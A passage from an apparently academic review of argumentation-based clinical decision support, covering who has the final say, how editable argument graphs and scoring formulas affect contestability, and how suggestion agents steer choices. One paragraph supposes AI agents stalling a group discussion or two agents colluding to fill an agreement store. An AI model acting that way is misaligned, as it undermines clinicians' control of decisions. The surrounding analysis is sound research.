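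The doctor has clear formal authority, since the exchange can only end with the system agreeing. It is harder to judge how much the system influences her choice. Accepting the recommendation takes one step and rejecting it may take several rounds, so a busy doctor may accept a treatment she would have replaced if that had been just as easy. The extra rounds are also the main benefit of the design, because without them a doctor who missed the meeting could overlook the objection about the patient's voice.

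The decision also affects later patients, because the system stores the arguments and preferences for reuse. Chang and colleagues want this for consistency and because the record can help train junior doctors. But the surgeon who appealed to the team's past practice was also relying on precedent, and a colleague had newer evidence against it. A physician might also choose the hemi-laryngectomy because a particular patient cares little about their voice. If the system stores this as a general preference for the operation, it will be a poor guide when the patient is a singer. Chang and colleagues recognise that such revisions to preferences depend on context, so the system would have to store the reason with the preference.

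The developers presented the prototype to several oncologists and simulated a meeting about a typical case of larynx cancer. The specialists found it useful for practice and teaching, but the papers give no figures. At first the system could take several hours to produce a recommendation, until the developers limited it to the nine available therapies. The specialists in the room accepted or rejected the recommendations themselves, so the trial did not show how an absent physician would deal with colleagues' objections.

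### The user of a recommendation system

CONSULT, a British research project, gives the last word to a user who may have no medical training. Its system helps stroke survivors manage their blood pressure at home, together with their clinicians. It combines sensor readings, the patient's health record, official treatment guidelines, and the preferences of the patient and doctor.

*Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions* (Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues) uses the example of a patient called Eric. He is 52 and overweight, has high blood pressure, and has just had a stroke. Eric would rather change his lifestyle than take drugs, but his general practitioner (GP) prefers a drug at a high dose.

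The system begins with five options: lifestyle changes, and a low or high dose of either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB). It drops the ARB because the ACE inhibitor is cheaper and considered equivalent, which leaves three options. The two doses of the ACE inhibitor exclude each other, and Eric sees lifestyle changes as an alternative to drugs, so the argument for lifestyle changes attacks the arguments for both doses.

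CONSULT treats a preference as an argument that can cancel an attack. The GP's preference for drugs cancels the attacks that lifestyle changes make on the two doses. Eric's preference conflicts with the GP's, so the result depends on whose preferences rank higher:

| Whose preferences rank higher | Treatments the system justifies |
|---|---|
| Eric's | Lifestyle changes only |
| The GP's | High-dose ACE inhibitor and lifestyle changes |

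When the GP's preferences rank higher, lifestyle changes remain because no argument attacks them. To exclude them, the GP would have to add an argument against them, for example that Eric's physical condition would prevent him from changing enough to affect his blood pressure.

Both rows of the table respect a human preference, but Eric leaves with a drug in only one of them. Kökciyan and colleagues compute both results but do not say who should set the ranking. Whoever sets it makes the final choice, perhaps through a software setting that neither Eric nor his GP sees.

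The system applies its rule on cost before it considers anyone's preferences, and that rule removes the ARB. The guideline offers the ARB to patients who cannot tolerate an ACE inhibitor, for example because it gives them a cough. But the system only considers side effects that Eric has already had, so he cannot choose the ARB to avoid the risk of a cough.

*Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making*, by Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, presents a later version that can also represent the reasons behind an attack as arguments. This would help Eric and his GP, because people may disagree about whether two treatments exclude each other. The paper describes decision support as giving recommendations and leaving the final decision to a human. How much choice the human has varies within the paper's example. Jane, a stroke survivor, cannot tolerate one type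 of blood pressure drug, so the system offers her a single alternative. For her back pain, however, it finds two painkillers, ibuprofen and naproxen, and she can state which one she prefers.

Jane chooses her painkiller from a list, so she can only choose well if the options on it are suitable. Both drugs are anti-inflammatories, which can raise blood pressure, and hers is already high. The rules exclude a painkiller that is unsuitable given her medical history, but only if somebody has entered the warning. A clinician on the project checked the system's recommendations, but Jane would find this hard to do herself.

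The developers tested CONSULT with six healthy volunteers, who used it in daily life for seven days. The volunteers measured their blood pressure, heart rate and heart rhythm, and recorded information such as their mood. For half the time they had only a dashboard, and for the other half they also had a simple chatbot, which started a conversation when their blood pressure was raised. The results show only that people could use the system for a week and answer the chatbot. None of the volunteers was a stroke patient who had to choose a treatment, so the pilot could not show whether patients understand the recommendations, reject bad ones or make better decisions. The team had approval for two further studies, one with stroke patients and one in which a panel of GPs would evaluate the recommendations.

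EQRbot, a later chatbot for CONSULT, gives patients more information before they decide. Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023) also say in *EQRbot* that the human has "the final word". The bot sends advice through Telegram and answers follow-up questions. Its explanations combine the scheme for action with a scheme for arguing from an expert's opinion. The critical questions include whether the expert is trustworthy, whether the opinion falls within the expert's field and whether other experts' opinions would achieve the same result.

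These are sensible questions for a patient who cannot check the medical claims herself. They make the decision partly about whom to believe, which is often how patients have to decide. But a patient can trust the expert completely and still not want the treatment, because she cares less than the expert does about the value it promotes.

### A group that has to agree

Shaheen and colleagues give the last word to everyone together. Their Experts' Dialogue Game is for human experts, artificial experts or both, although they have only tried it with people. They designed it after reading 14 papers about communication between medical specialists, many about hospital meetings on cancer patients. According to these papers, rank, workload and lack of confidence keep some doctors from speaking up. The game therefore gives everyone the same moves and a turn to use them.

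A participant can make a statement, reply to one, or ask another participant to explain, justify or clarify something. There is a commitment store for each participant and an agreement store for the group. Four rules determine what the group has agreed:

- A statement first goes into the speaker's own store.
- If another participant explicitly agrees with it, it also goes into the agreement store.
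- If anyone then asks for an explanation, justification or clarification of it, it leaves the agreement store.
- When the discussion ends, everything in the individual stores that does not conflict goes into the agreement store, because the rules count silence as agreement.

The discussion ends only when all participants consent. Anyone still waiting for an answer can refuse and point to the statement the others have ignored.

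In the main example, three experts discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, constipation, drowsiness, weight gain, dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. A clinical psychologist diagnoses depression and recommends walking and a healthy diet. An endocrinologist thinks the woman has hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, and persuades the other two. The psychologist then proposes blood tests for TSH, T4 and T3, three hormones that help show how the thyroid is working. The GP agrees, so all three tests enter the agreement store.

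The endocrinologist agrees to TSH and T4, does not mention T3 and moves to close the discussion. The psychologist refuses to close it without an answer about T3. Under the rules, the endocrinologist cannot reply to a recommendation with a reason against it, so she asks why the psychologist wants the test, and her question removes T3 from the agreement store. The psychologist wants to rule out an overactive thyroid. The endocrinologist considers T3 unnecessary at this stage because the patient has symptoms that fit an underactive thyroid. The psychologist accepts this, and the discussion ends without T3 in the record.

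Shaheen and colleagues also work out what would happen if the rules allowed an immediate reason against a recommendation. The endocrinologist would say that T3 is unnecessary, the psychologist would accept her reasoning, and all three would close the discussion sooner. But T3 would stay in the agreement store, because the endocrinologist would never have asked a formal question about the test.

| What the endocrinologist does about T3 | T3 in the final record? |
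|---|---|
| Asks for an explanation, then gives her reason against it | No |
| Gives her reason straight away (not allowed in the actual game) | Yes |
| Says nothing and agrees to close | Yes |

In the middle row, the three experts dropped the test in conversation, but the record lists it as agreed. Anyone ordering tests from the record would order one that the endocrinologist opposed and the psychologist had given up.

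The actual game avoids this mistake by making people raise doubts as questions. Shaheen and colleagues left out an "I disagree" move to prevent deadlock and to make people spell out the problem, since a bare "I disagree" gives a colleague nothing to answer. The drawback is that the game cannot distinguish an objection from curiosity. The paper defines a request for an explanation as coming from someone who already agrees with the claim and wants to know more. Yet if a junior doctor asks out of curiosity why T3 is useful, the test is removed from the agreement store, as it would be after an objection, and somebody has to remember to agree to it again.

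Silence also causes problems in the actual game. The final record contains the diagnosis of hypothyroidism alongside walking and a healthy diet, which the psychologist recommended for depression. Nobody challenged this advice after the group abandoned the diagnosis of depression. Walking will probably do the patient no harm, but an antidepressant could have stayed in the record in the same way. Even the diagnosis of hypothyroidism enters the agreement store only at the end, because the other two had explicitly agreed only with the endocrinologist's reasons for it.

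It is unclear whether the rules keep test T3 out of the record. Neither the psychologist nor the GP formally retracts it, so it should still be in their individual stores when the discussion ends. The last of the four rules would then put it back into the record unless it counts as a conflict. The worked example leaves T3 out, as the experts plainly intended, but the rules do not specify when a reason against a test conflicts with the test.

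Shaheen and colleagues argue that the game provides quality control because a recommendation needs explicit agreement from at least one other participant, but the advice about walking and diet shows otherwise. They acknowledge that the rule on silence assumes participants are assertive, and warn that an unassertive one could end up committed to things it does not believe. Yet they designed the game partly for people who find it hard to be assertive. A menu of polite questions may help these people speak, but if they still stay silent, the record will list them as having agreed.

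### What six medical students could test

Six final-year medical students in Barcelona tried the game as a web application. They worked in two groups of three, and each group had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice for a patient with a thyroid disorder. The patient's details came from a public dataset. The members of a group sat in one room but could communicate only through the application. In the first group, the researchers divided the patient's history among the members to see whether they would share it. The students found this unnatural, so in the second group one member received the whole history. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each group for 11 to 20 minutes.

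The students thought the application would be useful for discussions between specialties. One said that people would get used to requests for clarification if they knew the program required them, and would be less likely to find them rude. Another was glad that there was no "I disagree" option, because a colleague who said only that might cause offence. But three of the six wanted a way to agree partly, such as "I agree but", and three thought that a request to "justify" something sounded too aggressive to use in real life. Some also felt pressure to speak when their turn came, or feared forgetting an idea while they waited.

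No conflict arose in either group, so the study did not test how well the game handles disagreement. All six students were also at the same stage of training. Having a student challenge a professor would have better tested whether giving people the same moves can make up for unequal rank.

The study also provides little evidence about artificial participants, since it included none. A silent doctor may agree, be tired or not want to embarrass a colleague, whereas a silent agent may have no rule that applies to the patient. An agent could also upset the balance of the game without breaking any rules. If it questioned every recommendation, it would keep emptying the agreement store, and if it refused to close, it could hold up the whole group. One explicit agreement is enough to put a recommendation into the store, so two agents built on the same language model could fill it between them and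 leave the doctor to challenge each item. Shaheen and colleagues leave to future work how agents should choose their moves and whether the discussion is certain to end.

### Commanding a robot or arguing with it

Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, paired human players with a robot in a treasure hunt. The robot searched an arena that the player could not enter and sent back pictures. The team earned points for correctly identifying objects and lost points for mistakes. The robot did not have enough energy to search everywhere.

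Each of the 60 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, played with two robots. With "Mary", the human decided which rooms to visit, in what order, and what the pictures showed, and the robot obeyed. With "Fiona", the human and the robot each made a plan and then argued until they agreed on one, and they also had to agree about the pictures before submitting a guess. Half of the participants started with Mary and half with Fiona. The robots were physical for 27 participants and simulated for the other 33.

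The teams took longer to plan with Fiona, but then finished faster, travelled a shorter distance and scored higher. All four differences were significant at the 1 per cent level. Judging by the test statistics, the choice between Mary and Fiona explains about 32 per cent of the variation in planning time and about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, so the effect on scores was moderate.

In questionnaires, participants found it easier to collaborate with Fiona, trusted her more and felt that they understood the task better. There was no significant difference in how successful they felt, how much effort the dialogue took or how mentally demanding the game was, although Azhar and Sklar had expected the arguments to feel like more work. Most participants preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks. The analysis of trust counts several answers from the same person as if they came from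 different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but the difference is probably too large for this to explain it.

This is some of the best evidence that sharing a decision through argument can improve the result, but it does not show that the argument caused the improvement. With Mary, people planned the route from a map, without help from the computer. Fiona had a plan computed by a standard route-finding program, so the distances may have been shorter only because the program finds better routes than students do. A third robot that showed the human its plan and then did what it was told would have helped separate the two effects.

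That missing robot would also be the closest to a medical system, in which a doctor usually sees the advice and can ignore it. With Fiona, neither side had the last word, because the robot did not move until both agreed. The participants gave up the right to decide alone and were happier as a result, which is encouraging for joint decisions but also shows that satisfaction is a poor measure of control. The extra trust is welcome only if the robot is reliable, since people who trust a system can also accept its mistakes (over-reliance). Students lose only a few points when they lose a treasure, so they may give way more easily in this game than a doctor would about a patient.

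### Patient, doctor or team?

A system can keep a human in charge and still leave out the person the decision affects most. The prototype for cancer teams assesses treatments under five headings, in order of importance: survival, control of the disease, physical toxicity, psychological toxicity and the clinician's choice. It has no heading for the patient's choice. In the discussion of the larynx, five specialists weigh keeping the patient's voice against a small difference in the chance of a cure, and none of them mentions what the patient wants. The design does not require anyone to find out, though the physician with the final say may know.

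The patient should have the last word on some disagreements, but not all. Kökciyan and colleagues describe another disagreement between Eric and his GP, about whether Eric has had a mini-stroke. The GP relies on test results, while Eric says that he does not feel as if he had one. Here the GP's argument should count for more, because Eric's feeling is weak evidence about what happened in his brain, although it is much better evidence about whether he would rather take tablets or change his diet. Ranking the same person higher in both disagreements would settle one of them wrongly. CONSULT's graphs can hold a separate ranking for each disagreement, but somebody has to decide which are about facts and which are about what Eric wants. Many are about both, since the value of a lifestyle change depends partly on how likely it is to work.

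The argument for giving the treating doctor the last word is that she knows the patient and has to answer for the treatment. But a team knows more than any one of its members and can catch their mistakes. The Experts' Dialogue Game takes the team approach furthest, because the participant who presents the case has a special role only in the first turn. After that, a treating doctor would have the same standing as colleagues who may never have met the patient. This protects a junior specialist with a good objection, but it also lets one colleague keep the discussion open for as long as she likes while the patient waits.

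In practice, these final decisions can come one after another. Shaheen and colleagues expect the group's recommendation to go to the patient or the physician in charge, who can then ask for reasons. The team would decide what to recommend, the doctor would decide what to offer, and the patient would decide what to accept, giving informed consent as the final step. But the last person to decide can choose only from the options the others have left. If the team has ruled out radiotherapy and the doctor offers only an operation, the patient can refuse the operation but cannot choose radiotherapy.

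Asking the patient earlier would help, even if the physician kept the formal authority to decide. Under Chang and colleagues' rule, the physician has to answer every recorded attack on the chosen treatment. If the patient had said before the meeting that they would accept a slightly lower chance of a cure to keep a good voice, and someone had recorded this as an argument against removing the larynx, the specialists would have seen it during their discussion. A physician who still chose to remove the larynx would have had to answer both the patient's argument and the oncologist's.

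## Can a person overturn the result by adding or changing arguments?

A physician who disagrees with a system's recommendation can usually ignore it and prescribe something else. She controls the treatment, but the system's reasoning doesn't change, and a colleague who opens the same record tomorrow will see the same recommendation. Contestability would give her control over the reasoning too. A system is contestable if a person can challenge its output and a valid challenge changes that output.

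Both parts of this definition matter, because a doctor can object in a comment box without affecting the result, and a system that accepted every objection would drop correct recommendations as readily as wrong ones. A person or a formula therefore has to determine how much each objection counts.

### How an edit reaches the conclusion

Vasileiou and colleagues propose agents whose defining property is contestability. A language model writes the arguments, and a separate solver evaluates them. Each argument points to the passage it came from, so a reader can check whether the passage exists and supports the argument. When someone adds an argument or an attack, or changes a strength, the solver recalculates the whole graph.

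In one example, an agent argues against a treatment because of a possible interaction, and the physician replies that the patient's genetic profile reduces the risk. Her reply counts against the agent's objection, so the system may revise its recommendation. Many tools for explaining AI would let her ask why the system advised against the treatment, but would not let her correct the reason.

The pointers help her find invented or misread evidence, but they do not show which arguments are missing or how much a well-sourced argument should count.

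### Argumentative LLMs and the DF-QuAD formula

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had already built a system with this division between model and solver. Their method, Argumentative LLMs, judges whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and may do the same for each of those two arguments. It also gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is on its own. A formula turns the base scores into final strengths, and the system accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5, a threshold that Freedman and colleagues did not tune.

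Their main formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". For each argument, it combines the strengths of the attackers (a₁, a₂ and so on) into one number, A, and the strengths of the supporters (s₁, s₂ and so on) into another, S:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₘ)

If there are no attackers, A is 0, and if there are no supporters, S is 0. The formula then moves the argument's base score, b, up or down:

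- If S is larger than A, the final strength is b + (1 − b) × (S − A).
- If A is larger than S, the final strength is b − b × (A − S).
- If they are equal, the final strength is b.

Suppose the claim "prescribe X" has a base score of 0.5. One argument supports it with strength 0.8 (X treats the patient's condition), and another attacks it with strength 0.6 (X often causes nausea). The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60, so the system accepts it. The physician then adds a contraindication as a second attacking argument.

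| Strength of the physician's objection | A | S | Final strength of "prescribe X" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Accepted |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.54 | Accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Rejected |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.46 | Rejected |

The physician makes the same objection in the last three rows. Whoever sets the objection's strength can decide the result. At a strength of 0.3, the system has recorded her argument and calculated its effect correctly, but it still recommends X.

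She can also lose control of the decision if the numbers are different. If the claim had started at 0.9 instead of 0.5, an objection with the maximum strength of 1 would only lower it to 0.72. To get X rejected, she would also have to cut the strength of the supporting argument from 0.8 to about 0.55. Repetition has a similar effect. If the language model had written the supporting argument twice in different words, S would be 0.96, and the claim would survive her objection of strength 0.7, with a final strength of 0.54.

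The result also depends on the formula. Freedman and colleagues also tried the quadratic energy model, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the total, E, is negative, the final strength is b − b × E² / (1 + E²). With the objection at 0.3, E is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the claim ends at 0.495. The system now rejects X, although the arguments and their scores are the same as when DF-QuAD accepted it.

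### What a neutral starting point costs

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true and half false. They made the claims from existing question sets: one about common misconceptions, one that requires several steps of reasoning, and one from medical board exams. They compared Argumentative LLMs with simply asking the model, with asking it for a confidence score, and with letting it reason step by step (chain of thought). These are the results on the medical claims for the two best models:

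| Method | GPT-4o mini (% correct) | GPT-4o (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 74 | 85 |
| Confidence score | 71 | 82 |
| Chain of thought | 72 | 85 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5, one layer | 62 | 74 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5, two layers | 65 | 76 |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's own score, one layer | 71 | 83 |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's own score, two layers | 71 | 80 |

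Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs about as well as chain of thought. For medical claims, this is true only if each claim starts at the score the model itself gave it. When claims start at a neutral score, accuracy is 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with a direct question, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 500 claims.

When the model sets its own starting score, the arguments also add little, and most of the accuracy seems to come from that score. GPT-4o was right 82 per cent of the time when it only gave its confidence in the claim, and 83 or 80 per cent after it had added arguments. The arguments helped more in some other tests, such as the one on claims about misconceptions, where they raised the open model Mixtral's accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent.

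A physician's edits have the most effect in the less accurate version, where the claim starts at 0.5 and only the arguments change its score. The more accurate version starts from the model's own opinion of the claim, which may be too strong for one objection to overturn. Newer models may write and score arguments better, but a more confident first opinion would also be harder to overturn.

The conflict may be smaller when the question is which treatment suits a particular patient. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Its developers tested eight pairs of otherwise identical versions, and in every pair a neutral start did better than a score from the model. In one pair, the recommendations matched the expected answers 88 per cent of the time with a neutral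 start and 74 per cent with the model's score. The developers think this is probably because a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a specific patient. ArgEval sets its scores before it has the patient's details, whereas the medical claims in the earlier experiment already included them.

### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make a formula contestable, and prove that DF-QuAD has both:

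- Base score contestability: raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of an argument against the claim never increases it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers its final strength, and adding an argument against it never increases it.

An argument is on the claim's side if the number of attacks between it and the claim is even. A reply to an objection therefore counts in favour of the claim, because it attacks an attacker.

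These properties ensure that an edit never moves the result the wrong way, a useful assurance that a user arguing with a chatbot doesn't have. But they still allow an edit to have no effect. For example, if a claim has a base score of 0.6, a supporter of strength 1 and an attacker of strength 1, then A and S are both 1, so the claim stays at 0.6 and the system accepts it. However many objections the physician adds, A cannot go above 1, so the result will not change.

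The quadratic energy model has a stricter version of both properties, so her objection would lower the claim's score, though it might only fall from 0.90 to 0.89. Neither formula guarantees that a correct objection reverses a wrong recommendation. A formula also can't distinguish a correct objection from a mistaken one, because its only inputs are scores and links.

The published demonstration has the same limitation. The system had wrongly judged a claim to be false, partly because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, on the ground that the argument was fallacious, gave the right answer. But the researchers already knew the right answer. A user who mistook a sound argument for a fallacy could make the same edit and turn a right answer into a wrong one.

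### Who should set the strengths?

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns Argumentative LLMs into a web tool that lets users overturn the result. The model gives each argument a first confidence score, which the user can change with a slider, and buttons let the user add supporters and attackers. A physician could set the score of her contraindication to 0.7, or to 1, and see the recommendation change.

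OmouAI (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) is a system for debating public policy with simulated stakeholders and experts. When the user writes a message, a language model restates it as an argument and suggests what it attacks or supports. The user confirms or corrects the link and states her confidence on a five-level scale, which sets the argument's base score. The language model scores the simulated participants' arguments.

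This stops the model from scoring an argument lower because it contradicts the model's own position. But the result then depends partly on how confidently people express themselves. A careful doctor who says she is only fairly sure of a real contraindication may lose to an overconfident colleague with a weaker point. OmouAI also lets the user switch formulas during the discussion. This helps check whether a result depends on the formula, but it also lets someone keep switching until they get the answer they want.

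Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, go further and start from the result the user wants. Each link in their graphs has a weight that expresses how relevant one argument is to another. Their algorithm measures how sensitive the conclusion is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the conclusion reaches the desired strength. In the drug example with the objection at 0.3, lowering the supporting argument's link weight from 1 to 0.9 would bring the claim down to 0.5 and get X rejected.

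The sensitivities could show a physician which links to check before she relies on a recommendation. But she could also use the algorithm to find numbers that support a decision she has already made, without any new medical reason. Yin and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well on artificial graphs, but they did not test it with people.

The alternative is for the language model to score the physician's objections, as it scores its own arguments. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight models, first without a clinician's opinion and then with one, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that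 diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, though some of this was probably copying. When the clinician's reasoning left it out, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro in its high reasoning setting showed no decrease.

In longer disagreements, some models changed their answers easily and others kept theirs. A model that changes easily might score a mistaken objection too high, and one that rarely changes might score a sound objection too low. This is a conjecture about systems like ArgEval, because the study used simulated clinicians and no argument graphs. A partial remedy was to signal that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models tested this way, the signal recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefits of expert reasoning. Asking physicians how sure they are may therefore help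 even if their answer does not directly set the score.

### Corrections that affect other patients

In most of these systems, an edit affects only the current case. ArgEval's developers call this local contestability. ArgEval offers global contestability. It builds each patient's graph from a shared one, so a correction to a shared argument carries over to later patients to whom that argument applies.

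The developers tested ArgEval on 360 short patient descriptions that combined age, fitness, tumour location, a genetic marker and sex. An oncologist helped choose the medical details, and advised on and reviewed the rules that set the expected answers. The best version matched these answers 88 per cent of the time, about as often as a language model working alone. The scoring was lenient, because a score between 0.5 and 0.75 counted as correct whether the expected answer was "recommended" or "maybe recommended". In a case study, a correction based on a single patient substantially improved performance on the whole set.

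A bad correction would spread in the same way. One of ArgEval's stored objections to a treatment applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain needed for functions such as speech or movement, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of general fitness. If a physician raised the fitness cutoff to 70 because of one frail patient, the objection would also apply to every later patient with a score of 50 or 60, and their doctors might not know about the change. Local edits are safer in this respect. A hospital that allowed global edits would need to decide who may make them and who checks them.

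### Noticing what is missing, and having time to add it

The claim that editable graphs keep physicians in control assumes that the physician will notice a missing or mistaken argument and have time to correct it, and that the correction will receive a fair weight. The weight depends on the scores, while noticing and correcting the problem depend on the physician and her workload.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how hard it can be to notice a problem. The system extracts claims, evidence and assumptions from documents and lets a person arrange them in an editable graph. The language model can only propose changes, which enter the graph once the person accepts them. In one scenario, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour, twelve of them from studies in mice, and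 four against. In the clinical trial, 27.7 per cent of patients responded to the combination with the new drug, compared with 36.0 per cent on the existing treatment alone.

The case for the drug depended on the assumption that results in mice carry over to patients, which none of the papers stated. GroundWork showed this assumption as an inference, and the researcher in the scenario questioned it. Someone who read only the totals could easily have accepted the claim. The developers wrote the scenario, so it shows what an attentive user could do with the system but not how often real users would do it.

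The contraindication in the drug example may be even harder to catch, because the screen may give no hint of it. The physician has to compare the graph with what she knows about the patient, and she may be less inclined to do so when it is full of relevant, well-sourced arguments and looks complete.

Larger graphs also take longer to check, though smaller ones are more likely to leave something out. Dejl and colleagues limit ArgLLM-App's graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users, but each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a graph can contain up to 73 arguments, including the claim. At 20 seconds per argument, checking them all would take more than 24 minutes.

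### Studies with users

None of the recent user studies had practising clinicians edit an argument graph about a patient. Vink and colleagues interviewed a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunology researcher, all four from their professional networks, for about an hour each. The researchers demonstrated GroundWork while the participants described what they would inspect or do next, so the sessions did not test whether people can find and correct errors on their own.

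The participants liked being able to trace claims to their sources, but said the structure did not determine how much a piece of evidence should count. For the attorney, a supreme court ruling outweighs any number of lower ones. The immunologist gives little weight to papers that have not passed peer review, and the data analyst looks at how old the information is. The data analyst also worried about losing control by handing over the organising of documents, because organising them is how he or she comes to understand them. A physician who receives a finished graph might likewise understand the case less well and be less able to see what is missing.

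In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 people from a local university edited a system's reasoning, which was written as rules rather than arguments. They used a simple drag-and-drop tool to write rules they understood and agreed with, while trying to make the rules more accurate. The study aimed to learn what help people want when they edit, not whether editing gives them control.

The largest study, *Graphionale* (2026), had 204 participants, who could read maps of a model's reasoning but not change them. On verbal reasoning questions, the maps reduced excessive trust and helped people correct more of the model's errors, especially on hard questions. But people found the maps more demanding and less satisfying. The study gives some support to the idea that visible arguments help people notice mistakes, though its questions were well structured and lacked the conflicting values of many medical decisions.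 The researchers suggest editable maps as a next step.

Vasileiou and colleagues say that, besides the quality of joint decisions and the time they take, researchers still need to measure how easily people can find and correct mistakes, whether the corrections carry through the rest of the reasoning, and whether the system reduces or increases the user's mental effort.

They add that people need to know whether an argument rests on strong evidence or is speculation, when models disagree, and which conclusions would change if a premise changed.

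The formal results partly answer whether a correction will change the conclusion, because they show in which direction it can move the conclusion. The rest requires experiments with users. In medicine, researchers could give physicians realistic cases, some in which the graph lacks a decisive contraindication and some in which the recommendation is already right. They could then measure how often physicians add the missing objection, how long it takes, and whether the recommendation changes. They could also measure how often physicians overturn a correct recommendation.

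## How can suggested arguments steer what a person chooses?

A physician can add a missing contraindication to an argument graph only if she thinks of it, and what she thinks of depends partly on what she has just read. An agent that suggests arguments can therefore affect her decision without having any right to make it. The most detailed experiments on such agents come from Rosenfeld and Kraus, two computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2015), they tested six agents that follow a discussion between two people and suggest arguments to one of them. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions* (2016), they added three more agents and further data.

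### What people say next

An agent can suggest something the person would probably say anyway, or something she has probably not considered. To tell these apart it has to predict what she will say, so Rosenfeld and Kraus began by collecting discussions:

- In a questionnaire, 64 American online workers and 78 Israeli computer science students read six short scenarios and chose which of four arguments they would use next.
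- An archive of transcribed telephone calls supplied 33 conversations about capital punishment and 31 about trial by jury.
- In 72 online chats, 144 Israeli students discussed whether to get a flu vaccination. They could use only a fixed list of 20 arguments for it and 20 against.

The researchers drew the arguments on each topic as a graph and computed which ones are accepted under Dung's semantics. They called these arguments justified and checked whether people preferred them.

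In one scenario, a couple are discussing whether to buy an SUV. One says that it is the right choice, and the other replies that they cannot afford it. The participant takes the first speaker's side and can say that banks offer good car loans, that interest on car loans will be high, that SUVs are safe, or that taxes on SUVs are high. The argument about interest attacks the one about loans, and nothing attacks the other three, so the semantics accept every argument except the one about loans. But the loan argument was the most popular choice, at 37 per cent. About 35 per cent chose the tax argument, even though it counts against buying the SUV. Both arguments respond directly to the second speaker's remark about cost.

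Across the six scenarios, people chose a justified argument 67 per cent of the time, but in the SUV scenario, where three of the four options were justified, random choice would have produced one 75 per cent of the time. In the telephone calls and chats, between 41 and 49 per cent of the arguments people used were justified, depending on the topic and the semantics, which is similar to the 40 to 50 per cent of available arguments that were justified. Rosenfeld and Kraus also found that 22 per cent of the participants in these discussions contradicted themselves by using at least two arguments that attack each other.

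This gives designers reason to doubt that users will pick out the sound arguments from a screen that also shows unsound ones, but it doesn't count against the semantics as a standard of good reasoning.

Rosenfeld and Kraus made better predictions with a much simpler idea, that people would use the arguments closest to the last one anybody made or to the issue under discussion. They measured closeness by counting links in the graph, and called these measures relevance heuristics. In the telephone calls and chats, the best heuristic included the next argument in its top three predictions 57 per cent of the time.

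The researchers then trained a model to predict a person's next argument from the state of the discussion, the person's habits and an estimate of her opinion on the issue. The state of the discussion consisted of the last two arguments on each side and who had spoken last. The habits included how often she backed up her own earlier arguments. On capital punishment, the model's top three predictions included the person's next argument 71 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on how much of the conversation it had been given. The results for the other two topics were very similar.

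The model needed earlier discussions of the same topic. In another experiment, 150 people each had three discussions, a month apart, about compulsory voting, gambling and the flu vaccine. When the researchers tried to predict arguments on one topic from discussions of the other two, their top three predictions were right only 12 per cent of the time, far worse than the relevance heuristics, which need no training. A hospital that wanted predictions as good as the model made from same-topic discussions would probably need records of physicians arguing about the particular condition.

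### Nine agents and a flu vaccination

To compare the agents, Rosenfeld and Kraus arranged 153 new chats about flu vaccination between 306 people, nearly all of them students. One person in each pair had an agent, and each agent took part in 17 chats. The agent showed its user three suggestions after every argument from either side, except at the start of the chat. Users had to type out an argument rather than click on it, which the researchers intended to discourage lazy choices. Behind the scenes, a human expert matched what people typed to the list of 40 arguments.

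The researchers measured uptake as the share of a user's arguments that came from the suggestions, averaged over the users of each agent.

| The agent's three suggestions | Uptake (%) |
|---|---|
| The two likeliest arguments and the closest other one | 62 |
| The three closest arguments | 47 |
| Two predicted from discussions of other topics, and the closest other one | 42 |
| The three likeliest arguments not yet used | 26 |
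| Three predicted from discussions of other topics | 25 |
| The three likeliest arguments, including ones already used | 19 |
| The three closest justified arguments | 11 |
| Three arguments at random | 10 |
| The three most distant arguments | 3 |

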